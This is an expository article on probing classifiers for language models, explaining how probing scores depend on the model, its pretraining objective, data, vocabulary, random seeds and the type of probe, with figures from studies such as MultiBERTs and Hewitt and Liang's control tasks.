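# What probing results depend on: the probed model, its pretraining objective and data, and its vocabulary

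## What a probe measures and what its score depends on

Probing is a method for finding out what a language model's internal states contain. A researcher takes a model already trained on a large body of text, runs labelled sentences through it and stores the list of numbers it computes for each word. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the word, such as its part of speech, from those numbers alone. If the probe also predicts the property correctly in new sentences, the numbers contain information about that property in a form the probe can use. The results depend a good deal on which model is probed, though researchers often present them as facts about language models in general.

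Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, ran one probing setup on three models of the same size, BERT (2018), XLNet (2019) and ELECTRA (2020). Compared with BERT, linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. The models' ranking also changed between tasks. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of a classifier's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds; 100 is perfect. BERT scored higher than XLNet on naming the grammatical relation between two words (94.18 to 93.93), while XLNet scored higher on classifying the relation in meaning between two phrases (82.07 to 80.63). The quarter-point difference on the grammatical task may well be noise, so it proves little on its own.

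Newer models are no more uniform. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) covers six open models and uses BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which one small change makes a sentence ungrammatical. For example, "Many girls insulted themselves" becomes "Many girls insulted herself". Probes on Gemma-2-2B did better than probes on OLMo-2-7B on agreement (0.97 against 0.91) but worse on ellipsis (0.64 against 0.69). The paper gives two scores for each model. These are the lower ones, and the higher ones also favor Gemma on agreement and OLMo on ellipsis.

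### From text to vectors

All of these models are transformers, the network design behind nearly every language model since 2018. A tokenizer first cuts the text into units called tokens, each of which must be in a fixed list, the vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Frequent words usually have their own entry, and rarer words are split into several tokens. For example, the sentence "Guests book rooms in Sandhamn" ends with the name of a Swedish village, which is split into Sand, ham and n in the translation data of *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018). With that split, the sentence's five words make seven tokens.

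The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. BERT adds a vector for the token's position and another that marks which of two input sentences it belongs to, and passes the sum to the first layer. Each layer uses an operation called attention to mix some information from other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, and then puts each vector separately through a small network. This produces one new vector of the same length per token, which goes into the next layer. The base version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the large version has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. A representation is the vector the model computes for a token at a given layer. Researchers get representations of whole words or sentences by picking or averaging token vectors.

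The looked-up vector for "book" is the same whether the word is a noun or a verb, so the information that distinguishes the two has to come from the surrounding tokens. BERT's attention covers the tokens on both sides. In OpenAI's GPT, each token can attend only to the tokens before it, so the vector for "book" can include information from "Guests", to its left, but not from "rooms", to its right. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as GPT, but a probe may still score lower on the GPT vector because of this difference in attention alone.

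### Pretraining objectives

A transformer's weights start out random. Pretraining adjusts them by having the model repeatedly make predictions about text, with the correct answers taken from the text itself. This prediction task is the pretraining objective. BERT was pretrained on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, while *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Five objectives are common in probing comparisons.

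| Objective | What the model has to go on | What it must produce | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Guests book | rooms | GPT, Llama, OLMo |
| Masked-word prediction | Guests (blank) rooms in Sandhamn | book | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Permuted prediction | "rooms", "in" and "Guests", in their places, because they came first in a shuffled order | book | XLNet |
| Replaced-token detection | Guests book planes in Sandhamn | "planes" is a replacement, the rest is original | ELECTRA |
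| Span filling | Guests (blank) in Sandhamn | book rooms | T5 |

The models that Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) class as decoder-only in *Towards Transparent AI* are trained to predict the next token, and they generate text by repeating that prediction. They can't attend to tokens on the right, because the token to be predicted is there. Masking hides the tokens to be predicted, so the model can attend to both sides. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens for prediction and replaced most of them with a mask token. Because the mask token never appears once the model is in use, they left a tenth of the picked tokens unchanged and replaced another tenth with random ones.

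Permuted prediction, the objective of *XLNet* (2019), is meant to provide both. The model predicts tokens one after another, but in a shuffled order, so when it predicts "book" it may already have seen words to the right. As *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) explains, this removes the blank marker and masked prediction's assumption that the missing words are independent of one another.

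ELECTRA is trained with two networks. A generator fills in blanks, and a discriminator labels every token as original or replaced. People keep the discriminator after training. T5 also has two parts, an encoder that processes the damaged text and a decoder that generates the missing stretches token by token. A probing study of T5 therefore has to state which part its vectors came from.

### One probing experiment, step by step

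Suppose the property is part of speech. The labels come from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in many languages in which each word has one of 17 classes. In the example sentence, "Guests" and "rooms" are nouns, "book" is a verb, "in" is an adposition and "Sandhamn" is a proper noun.

The researcher first freezes the model's weights, then runs each sentence through the model once and stores the vector of every word at every layer. For BERT base that makes 13 vectors per word, counting the one that enters the first layer. "Sandhamn" is split into three pieces, so it has three vectors at each layer but only one label, and the researcher has to choose how to represent it. Li and Subramani, who probed 25 models from BERT to Llama 3.1, kept the vector of the last piece.

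Next comes the training of the probe, separately for each layer. A simple probe multiplies the vector $h$ by a table of weights $W$, adds a constant $b$ for each class and turns the results into probabilities:

$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

With 17 classes and 768 numbers per vector, $W$ and $b$ hold 13,073 weights, compared with 110 million in the model. Training adjusts only these weights until the probabilities fit the labels of the training sentences. The researcher then runs the probe on sentences held back from training and counts how often it is right. BERT base gets 13 scores, one per layer, and the researcher repeats the procedure for each new model.

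A high score shows that a classifier of this kind can read the property off the vectors. How much information the vectors hold is a separate matter. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image classifiers, explained why with the data processing inequality. If a network computes $Y$ from $X$, and $Z$ from $Y$ alone, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

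where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable tells about another. So no layer can add information about the image that the layer before it lacked. Yet in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 near the end of the network. The later layers had put the information into a more convenient form.

Language models complicate this a little. The inequality holds for all the vectors of a sentence taken together, whereas the vector of a single token can gain information from its neighbours, as that of "book" must. When a score rises from one layer to the next, information may have arrived or may only have become easier to read, and the score alone does not settle which. (Whether the model makes any use of it is a further question.)

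### Four arguments, one score

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gave the ingredients a notation that makes it easy to spot what a write-up has left out. Call the probed model $f$. It maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$, and it learned to do so from an original dataset $D_O$; its representation of $x$ at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a predicted property $\hat{z}$, and a second dataset, $D_P$, serves to train and test it. The score is then

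$$\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, D_O, D_P)$$

In the running example, $f$ is BERT, $D_O$ is the books and Wikipedia, $g$ is the classifier with its 13,073 weights, and $D_P$ is the tagged sentences. A claim like "BERT encodes part of speech" specifies $f$ and only implies $D_P$. This omission matters because the other arguments also affect the score, sometimes by a lot.

A probe's score depends partly on the probed model, $f$. Conneau and colleagues trained three kinds of sentence encoder on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then trained a probe on each encoder's output to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. The probe was right 87.3% of the time with one encoder, 47.3% with another and 29.2% with the third. The two encoders with the higher scores used the same type of recurrent network but reduced a sentence to a single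 vector in different ways.

They also switched the training task of the best of these encoders to English-to-French translation. Accuracy on word content dropped from 87.3% to 58.3%, while accuracy on the depth of the sentence's syntactic tree rose from 41.6% to 51.7%. The training text also changed, so it is unclear from these figures which change was responsible. The notation does not distinguish the two either, because PERF has no separate argument for the pretraining objective. The objective is represented partly by $f$, which has to produce $\hat{y}$, and partly by $D_O$, which supplies the correct answers.

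Scores also depend on the type of probe. In *Probing Linguistic Knowledge in Italian Neural Language Models across Language Varieties*, Miaschi, Sarti and colleagues probed seven models for 82 features of Italian sentences, once with a linear probe and once with a small neural network. AlBERTo, which was trained on tweets, scored worst with the neural network, while a version of UmBERTo trained on Wikipedia scored worst with the linear probe. Averaged over the models, the linear probe did far better on vocabulary richness (0.70 against 0.34, where 1 is perfect) and somewhat worse on syntactic relations (0.65 against 0.74). Belinkov mentions a few studies in which a more complex probe raised the scores without changing the ranking of representations, but calls this evidence somewhat anecdotal. The seven Italian models had similar overall scores, so perhaps the choice of probe changes rankings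 mainly when models score about the same.

Belinkov notes that hardly anyone has studied how the size and composition of the probing dataset $D_P$ affect results. One task from Conneau and colleagues suggests how composition can affect a score. The probe has to identify the tense of a sentence's main verb. In 95.2% of the test sentences, that tense is also the most common one in the sentence. A plain average of word vectors, which ignores word order, scores 89.1%. It would presumably do worse on sentences with more mixed tenses.

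Even PERF stands for a choice. On the task where XLNet beat BERT by F1, Fayyaz and colleagues also measured how far the vectors shorten a description of the labels, and there BERT came out slightly ahead, 3.04 to 2.97. (The F1 score draws on a mix of all layers and the other figure on the best single layer, which may be part of the reason.)

The notation has no separate symbol for the vocabulary, which is part of $f$. Before pretraining, a program usually builds the vocabulary from character sequences that are frequent in some body of text, which need not be $D_O$. Two models with the same layers, objective and pretraining text can therefore still split "Sandhamn" differently and give the probe different vectors for it. Early studies could hold this constant. Conneau and colleagues fed all their encoders the same ready-made word vectors, partly to isolate the effect of the encoder. Someone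 who compares BERT with Llama can't do this, and published papers often don't give enough detail to make up for it. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and complain that many include only partial data on their models, although results depend on architecture, size, tokenization and training data.

### How BERT came to stand for all models

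Probing began as a way of comparing models. *What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015), one of the two earliest probing studies by Belinkov's count, trained linear classifiers to predict part of speech, case, gender, tense and a few other features from word vectors. It compared six methods of making the vectors, in seven languages. The vectors were static, so a word had the same vector in every sentence. Four of the methods averaged 80 to 82% accuracy across tasks, and another, GloVe, was about ten points lower.

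The other study, *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015), concerned facts about the world. It used the vectors of countries and cities to predict their entries in Freebase, a large database, with about 30% less error than a baseline that always guessed the most common or the average value. It predicted latitude and longitude well but did worse than the baseline on numeric country codes, which is unsurprising because those codes are unrelated to how people write about a country.

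Alain and Bengio introduced their "probes" a year later and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. In their image classifiers, the probes' performance improved almost steadily with depth. But the probes had the same task as the classifiers, so training had shaped the last layer to suit them. The last layer of a language model is trained for the pretraining objective, which does not reward making part of speech easy to read. In the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, probes for syntax most often did best in the middle layers.

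In 2018, Conneau and colleagues published ten ready-made probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences. BERT appeared the same year and set records on eleven language tasks. Devlin and colleagues released the code and the trained models, so anyone could download one, freeze it and probe it. BERT accounts for 30% of the results that Graichen and colleagues collected, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. They attribute this to BERT's early release, strong performance and suitability for many kinds of question. Only 13% of the studies compare models that attend in both directions with models that attend only to the left.

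How well probing results from BERT generalize to other models depends on the property probed. Li and Subramani found that inflection, such as past tense or plural, was readable at every layer in all types of model, including BERT. In English, a linear probe also identified a word's base form accurately in early layers, but less accurately in deeper ones. The drop was largest in BERT and its relative DeBERTa, and smaller in large models trained on next-token prediction. A control test suggests that much of this accuracy reflects surface cues, so it may reveal little about meaning. Still, predictions based on BERT would overestimate how much the accuracy drops in the large models that came later.

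## Choosing models so that a difference can be explained

Suppose a part-of-speech probe scores 96% on one model and 95% on another. A researcher might interpret the gap as a difference between those two models, a difference between the training methods that produced them, or the effect of one part of the training, such as the pretraining objective. These claims can sound nearly the same in a paper's abstract, but testing them requires very different sets of models.

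### A trained model, a recipe and a factor

A claim about a trained model concerns one set of weights, such as the BERT base model that Google released in 2018. Probing that model on a decent test set is enough to test the claim. Anyone who runs the same probe on the same weights should get about the same score.

A recipe is everything somebody would need to train the model again: the network, the objective, the text, the vocabulary and settings such as the number of training steps. A second run normally produces different weights, because it has a different seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. A claim about a recipe therefore needs several runs. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish in this way between an artifact and the procedure that created it. If $L(s)$ is the score of the run with seed $s$, the score of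 the recipe is the average over all possible seeds,

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_S[L(S)]$$

and the mean of the available runs is an estimate of it.

Testing a claim about one factor requires two training recipes that differ only in that factor, with several seeds of each. For example, the claim might be that masked prediction makes part of speech easier to read than next-token prediction does. The quantity of interest is the difference between the recipes, $\delta = \theta' - \theta$. With one model from each recipe, a researcher can measure only $L'(s') - L(s)$, which mixes $\delta$ with the random effects of the two seeds.

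More seeds can't isolate the effect of the pretraining objective if the training recipes also differ in other ways. Sellam and colleagues released 25 runs of BERT base, and another team released ten runs of GPT-2 in 2021. Probing all of them could show convincingly that the two recipes lead to different scores. But GPT-2 was also trained on different text and uses a different vocabulary, so the objective would be only one of several possible reasons.

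Belinkov warned in 2021 that models tend to be pretrained on different datasets, so an apparent difference between models may really be due to the data. He wrote that researchers would ideally compare several architectures trained on one dataset, or one architecture trained on several datasets. Such experiments were scarce at the time.

### Six released models on seventeen tasks

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, ran both an uncontrolled and a controlled comparison. The uncontrolled comparison covered six released models and seventeen English probing tasks. In some tasks, the probe labels a single word, for instance with its part of speech, its supertag (a fine-grained syntactic category) or the sense of a preposition. In others, it marks names, grammatical errors or phrases joined by "and". In the rest, it predicts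 whether a grammatical, semantic or coreference relation links two words, and in some cases which relation.

They trained a separate linear probe on each layer and reported the best layer. The averages below cover only the ten results that had earlier published scores for comparison, so they exclude some of the seventeen tasks.

| Model | Network | Context | Pretraining text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
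| BERT large | Transformer, 24 layers | Both sides | 3.3 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia | 85.07 |
| BERT base | Transformer, 12 layers | Both sides | Same as BERT large | 84.09 |
| ELMo (original) | Recurrent, 2 layers | Both sides, from two separate models | 800 million tokens of shuffled news sentences | 81.58 |
| ELMo (4-layer) | Recurrent, 4 layers | Same as original ELMo | Same as original ELMo | 81.58 |
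| ELMo (transformer) | Transformer, 6 layers | Same as original ELMo | Same as original ELMo | 80.97 |
| OpenAI transformer | Transformer, 12 layers | Left side only | 800 million tokens of books, in lower case | 75.01 |
| GloVe | None (static vectors) | None | Web text | 59.94 |

A linear probe on BERT large scored above the 83.44 average of the best earlier systems without pretraining, many of which were built for a single task.

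The OpenAI transformer scored ten points below BERT large. It was the only model restricted to context on the left, and Liu and colleagues took its low scores as further evidence that context from both sides is crucial. They may well be right, but the comparison can't establish this because the models also differed in other ways. Compared with BERT large, the OpenAI model had a different objective, half as many layers, a quarter as much training text and no capital letters. Compared with the original ELMo, it was a transformer instead of a recurrent network, and it was trained on continuous books instead of shuffled news.

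Capitalization alone matters quite a bit. Liu and colleagues say that training on lowercased text hurt the OpenAI model on tasks like finding named entities, where a capital is an obvious clue. The model scored 58.14 on that task, against 82.85 for the original ELMo and 53.22 for GloVe. Without named entities, its average gap to ELMo shrinks from 6.6 points to 4.5. More than a third of the total gap therefore comes from one task, where the model had a known handicap unrelated to the direction of its context. It beat ELMo on two other tasks, detecting grammatical errors (33.10 to 29.37) and judging whether an event happened (74.03 to 73.20).

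Two comparisons in the table are much cleaner. The three ELMo models differ only in their network architecture, and the transformer version averages 0.6 points lower than the recurrent ones. BERT base and BERT large differ mainly in size, and the larger one scores a point higher. But each score comes from only one training run, so these small gaps could be due to the random seed.

The probe also has to be the same for every model. When Liu and colleagues replaced the linear probe on the original ELMo with a small neural network, its score for detecting grammatical errors rose from 29.37 to 47.45. This 18-point gain is larger than the 17 points by which ELMo trailed BERT large with the linear probe.

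In the recurrent ELMo models, the first layer above the word vectors was consistently the most useful across tasks, whereas in the transformers the best layer varied by task and was usually near the middle. To find out why, Liu and colleagues trained new output layers on each layer of the three ELMo models to predict the next and previous tokens. The layers that did well at this pretraining task tended to do worse on the probing tasks.

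Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the models differ in many respects and that controlling for all the differences was outside the scope of their work.

### Twelve pretraining tasks on the same text

For their controlled comparison, Liu and colleagues fixed the network (the original ELMo) and the text (the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed English) and varied only the pretraining task. They used twelve tasks. One was language modelling in both directions. The other eleven used the treebank's hand-made labels and were mostly probing tasks from the first experiment, such as part of speech, supertags and syntactic relations. They then probed every resulting model on nine target tasks. They left out BERT and the OpenAI transformer because, they said, the code for pretraining them was not public.

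The table gives averages over the target tasks for some of the models. These averages aren't comparable with the ones above, which cover other tasks. Layer 0 turns a word's characters into a vector without using context, and the mix is a learned weighted average of all layers.

| Pretraining | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 66.53 | 65.91 | 65.82 | 66.49 |
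| Classifying syntactic relations | 56.15 | 64.41 | 63.60 | 66.07 |
| Supertags | 56.70 | 64.45 | 63.71 | 66.06 |
| Finding joined phrases | 50.24 | 49.93 | 48.42 | 56.92 |
| None (random weights) | 52.14 | 39.26 | 39.39 | 54.42 |
| Language modelling on a much larger news corpus | 64.40 | 79.05 | 77.72 | 78.90 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that language modelling is the best of the twelve pretraining objectives on average. But its lead over classifying syntactic relations is 0.42 points when the layers are mixed, and they don't report how much scores vary between seeds. The lead is wider for single layers, at about two points, but language modelling gets its best score at layer 0, which has no context. So on this small corpus, language modelling was apparently best at teaching the properties of individual words.

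Pretraining on a task related to the target task usually worked better. For example, when the target was classifying syntactic relations in web text, pretraining on the same task in the treebank helped most, and supertagging, chunking and several other syntactic tasks also helped more than language modelling. So even in a controlled comparison, the best pretraining objective depends on the probing task.

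The amount of text had the biggest effect. The same network with the same language modelling objective improved from 66.53 to 79.05 when it was trained on the billion-word corpus of the released ELMo. That gain of 12.5 points is larger than the 9.6-point gap between the best and worst of the twelve pretraining tasks on the mix of layers. The ranking of objectives therefore comes from a setting with very little data. It is unknown whether supertags would match language modelling on a billion words, and hand-labelling that much text is hardly practical.

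### How much scores move between seeds

Sellam and colleagues trained BERT base 25 times, changing only the random seed. In one experiment they froze these models and trained a small neural network, effectively a probe, on the models' vectors to decide whether two expressions refer to the same person. They tested this probe on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences that combine 60 occupations with male, female and neutral pronouns.

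Accuracy varied little across seeds, at 62.6% ± 1.2. Sellam and colleagues also computed a bias score, the correlation between the classifier's gender bias for each occupation and the actual gender balance in that occupation. This score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds, so a study of only one model could have found almost no bias in BERT or a lot of it.

Part of this range comes from training the classifier, which also starts from random weights. To separate this effect from that of pretraining, Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers per model and averaged their results. These averages had a spread of 0.11 across models. When they instead drew groups of five classifiers at random, regardless of model, the spread was only 0.05. Most of the variation therefore comes from pretraining.

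They then trained 25 more classifiers on each of five models. Four of the models had closer scores than before, but the fifth was an outlier. Its bias score was 0.571, against 0.368 for one of the others, a significant difference (p = 0.009). The test is sound, but it compares two individual models trained with the same recipe. If one of them had been produced with a new debiasing method, a paper could have reported a significant effect even if the method did nothing.

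The BERT that Google released may be a little unusual. The 25 new models scored 1.9 to 2.9 points higher than it did after fine-tuning for question answering on SQuAD 2.0, but they all scored lower on recognizing duplicate questions. Seeds may not fully explain these differences, because Sellam and colleagues also trained for twice as many steps and changed a few other settings. Still, a large share of the probing literature is based on that one set of weights.

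In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) provide models trained on next-token prediction, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. They probed all fifty models for seven properties, from part of speech to the topic of a text, and found that the representations remain similar across seeds, which is reassuring for anyone who compares average probing scores.

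Two of the ten largest models were exceptions, though. Their training loss jumped, and they ended up with clearly lower accuracy on multiple-choice and word-prediction tests. At that rate, a researcher who trained only one model of this size would have a one in five chance of getting such a run. Three runs picked at random from these ten would have a 53% chance of including at least one outlier, but it would have a good chance of standing out from the other runs.

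Models with similar average scores can also behave differently. On two of the question sets, models of the same size with different seeds had about the same accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual answers (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Neither study measured layer profiles. The PolyPythias probe, for instance, uses a learned mix of all layers. So if a property peaks one layer later in one model than in another, and each was pretrained only once, the seed could explain the difference. Checking this for BERT base requires no pretraining, because the 25 models are public.

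### Model size as a factor

Size is the easiest factor to isolate, because developers often release models of several sizes trained with the same recipe. Liu and colleagues found that BERT large beat BERT base on eight of the ten scores. The biggest gain was 3.2 points, for detecting grammatical errors. The larger model scored 0.2 points lower on one of the two part-of-speech datasets.

The best layers moved too, roughly in proportion to depth. Chunking (splitting a sentence into short phrases) peaked at layer 7 of 12 in BERT base and layer 14 of 24 in BERT large. Supertags peaked at layers 8 and 16, named entities at 9 and 17, and coreference at 11 and 21. Many of these peaks are very flat. Layers 9 and 10 of BERT base, for example, differ by 0.05 points on named entities. But the pattern is regular enough that comparing layer 8 of one model with layer 8 of the other would be a mistake.

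Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, found something similar without training a probe. They took ambiguous words such as *aceite*, which can mean olive oil or motor oil, and measured the distance between a model's vectors for the same word in two sentences. They compared these distances with people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. The distances from larger models matched the ratings better, and models of one family separated the meanings at similar relative depths. They describe the comparison of model sizes as exploratory.

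The PolyPythia models are better suited to isolating size, because they were all trained on the same text for the same number of steps, with ten seeds per size. Even so, whether size helps with syntax depends on the score. Van der Wal and colleagues report that probing F1 rose with size for both syntactic and semantic tasks. They also measured codelength, the number of bits needed to send the labels given the representations, relative to the codelength for an untrained model. By that measure, size made little difference to syntactic tasks, while models above 100 million weights did 5 to 10 points better on semantic ones.

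In newer models, the effect of size can disappear because the task is too easy. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* trained probes on BLiMP sentences and tested them on a separate set of synthetic ones. For all six models, which had 1 billion to 9 billion weights, the area under the curve was 0.97 or 0.98, meaning the probe had a 97% or 98% chance of ranking a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one. The larger Llama and the larger Gemma each scored 0.01 higher than the smaller model in its family, but OLMo-2-7B also scored 0.01 higher than OLMo-3-7B, which is the same size. A task this easy can't show much about the effect of size, even with more models.

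A wide range of tasks makes this less likely. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) describes Holmes, a probing benchmark that Waldis and colleagues published in 2024, as comparing the linguistic competence of models across architectures and sizes. According to *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), the shorter version, FlashHolmes, has nearly 200 datasets for 66 tasks in morphology, syntax, semantics, discourse and reasoning, and suits small, large and compressed models. But more tasks don't make the models more comparable. Among released models, the larger ones are often also newer and trained on far more text, so a correlation between size and score may partly reflect the data.

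Even when two models share a training recipe, a difference in their size can also change the size of the probe. A linear probe for 17 parts of speech has 13,073 weights on BERT base and 17,425 on BERT large, because BERT large produces longer vectors. Some of the advantage of a larger model could come from the larger probe.

### A design with 24 models

To find out how the objective, the corpus and the vocabulary each affect a probing score, a researcher can train models for every combination of the three, which statisticians call a factorial design. With two objectives (masked and next-token prediction), two corpora (encyclopedia and news) and two vocabularies (8,000 and 32,000 entries), there are $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ combinations. Training each with three seeds makes 24 models.

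A plan that needs less compute is to start from one combination, say masked prediction on the encyclopedia with an 8,000-entry vocabulary, and change one factor at a time. That takes four recipes and 12 models. At the 1,728 chip-hours that Sellam and colleagues needed for each BERT base, the larger plan would take about 41,500 chip-hours and this one about 20,700, so most people would choose much smaller models.

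The cheaper plan can't show interactions, cases where the effect of one factor depends on another. Here are some invented scores, averaged over corpora and seeds:

| | 8,000 entries | 32,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction | 94 | 95 |
| Next-token prediction | 92 | 90 |

Starting from the top-left score, the larger vocabulary adds one point and next-token prediction lowers it by two. Someone who knew only these two effects would expect a score of 93 for the combination, but it is 90. With next-token prediction, the larger vocabulary lowers the score by two points instead of raising it by one, so its average effect, minus half a point, doesn't describe its effect under either objective.

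The full design also uses its models more efficiently. To estimate the effect of the objective, it compares 12 models with 12 others, while the cheaper plan compares three with three. If the scores of one recipe have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds, the standard error of a difference between two groups of $n$ models is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}$$

which comes to $0.41\sigma$ for the full design and $0.82\sigma$ for the cheaper one. Matching the full design by changing one factor at a time would take 12 seeds for each of four recipes, or 48 models. Interactions are harder to pin down than average effects. The interaction in the table, the difference between +1 and −2, has a standard error of $0.82\sigma$ in the full design.

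Even when two models are meant to differ in only one respect, the researcher has to decide what to hold equal. A smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens, so the researcher can equalize the amount of text or the number of tokens, but not both. BERT predicts 15% of the tokens in a passage, while a next-token model predicts nearly all of them, so training on the same text gives the two models different numbers of predictions. Either choice is defensible, but the paper should state which one was made.

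### When a one-point gap means something

Whether a one-point gap between two objectives is meaningful depends on $\sigma$, as the table below shows for three values. The second column gives the chance that two single runs of the same recipe differ by at least a point. The other columns give the 95% confidence interval around an observed one-point gap in each design, assuming normally distributed scores and the same spread for every recipe.

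| σ, in points | Same recipe, a point or more apart | Interval with 12 models | Interval with 24 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 24% | −0.1 to 2.1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 56% | −1.3 to 3.3 | −0.04 to 2.04 |

If the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 points, even a single run of each model is decent evidence. At 0.6, the larger design can distinguish the gap from zero, but the smaller one can't. At 1.2, neither can, and two runs of the same recipe are more likely than not to differ by at least a point. A value of 1.2 is realistic for at least some tasks, since Sellam and colleagues found that spread for accuracy on Winogender, if their "plus or minus" is a standard deviation.

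These intervals leave out the noise from a limited test set. With 720 test sentences and an accuracy of 62.6%, that noise has a standard error of about 1.8 points for a single model, although some of it cancels when models are compared on the same sentences. Sellam and colleagues therefore propose the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for noise from both the seeds and the test set. It repeatedly samples seeds and test examples at random, with replacement, and recomputes the gap each time. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the gap has the opposite sign to the one hypothesized.

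Ignoring the variation from either seeds or examples can change the conclusion. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT using text with swapped pronouns. They either pretrained models from scratch on this text or continued training existing models on it. Pretraining from scratch gave a bias score 0.064 lower. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the examples, and 0.132 when they resampled both, so the apparent advantage could easily be chance.

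When both versions start from the same trained weights, as with a model before and after extra training, comparing them in pairs, seed by seed, cancels much of the seed variation. Sellam and colleagues found this way that extra training on swapped pronouns reduced bias by 0.162 (p = 0.001), even though the ranges of scores before and after overlapped. Models that differ in objective or vocabulary from the start can't be paired like this.

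Many researchers can't pretrain models, so they have to compare a recipe available in many seeds, such as BERT base, with a model available from only one run. Sellam and colleagues recommend computing an interval from the recipe with many seeds and reporting where the single model's score falls. If the score is well outside the interval, the single model probably differs from models trained with the other recipe. They advise interpreting such results conservatively, because it is unknown how much the score would vary if the single model's recipe were run again.

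## Choosing a probe, a baseline and a score

Even when neither the seeds nor the test set can explain a gap between two models, one may score higher because its vectors suit the probe better, not because they are more informative.

### Why raw accuracies are hard to compare

Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that, in the extreme case where a representation preserves everything in the sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A high score then reflects the probe and its training data at least as much as the model.

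Models also differ in the width and scale of their vectors, which have little to do with language. With 17 classes, a linear probe has 69,649 weights on vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common width for models with 8 billion weights. That is over five times as many as on BERT base. If one model's vectors are exactly another's divided by ten, they hold the same information, but a linear probe needs weights ten times as large to make the same predictions. Researchers often train probes with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, which would be a hundred times as large for those weights. Training may therefore produce a probe with smaller weights and worse predictions.

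The best type of classifier can also differ between representations. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, trained 21 classifiers on each of five representations to predict the semantic role of a preposition, with ten runs per classifier. With a linear probe, RoBERTa large scored 77.5 to 77.9% and BERT base 75.9 to 76.6%. The ranking reversed with a network that had hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, where BERT base scored 75.5 to 78.8% and RoBERTa large 73.7 to 75.7%. One of the networks ranged from 64.3 to 72.2% on BERT large across its ten runs, while no linear probe varied by more than 0.7 points. The test set had only 457 prepositions, so all of these scores are rather coarse.

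### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. For each distinct word in the corpus, they drew a random part-of-speech tag, with common tags drawn more often, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Book" might be tagged as an adverb everywhere, whether it is used as a noun or a verb. The tags in this "control task" are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only succeed by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Even a probe that has memorized every tag in the training data has to guess on words that never appeared there.

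Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo above the word vectors, with 45 possible tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
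| Network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same network with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so it uses its extra capacity almost entirely to memorize. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units reduces this memorization and barely lowers accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, doesn't help here.

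Low selectivity doesn't always disqualify a probe. When the task was to find the word that another word depends on grammatically, a network probe scored 92.3% and a simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0%, although the network scored even higher on the control task (93.0%). Hewitt and Liang concluded that the bilinear probe can't extract some information about syntactic trees, and that a network may be the right choice for extracting it.

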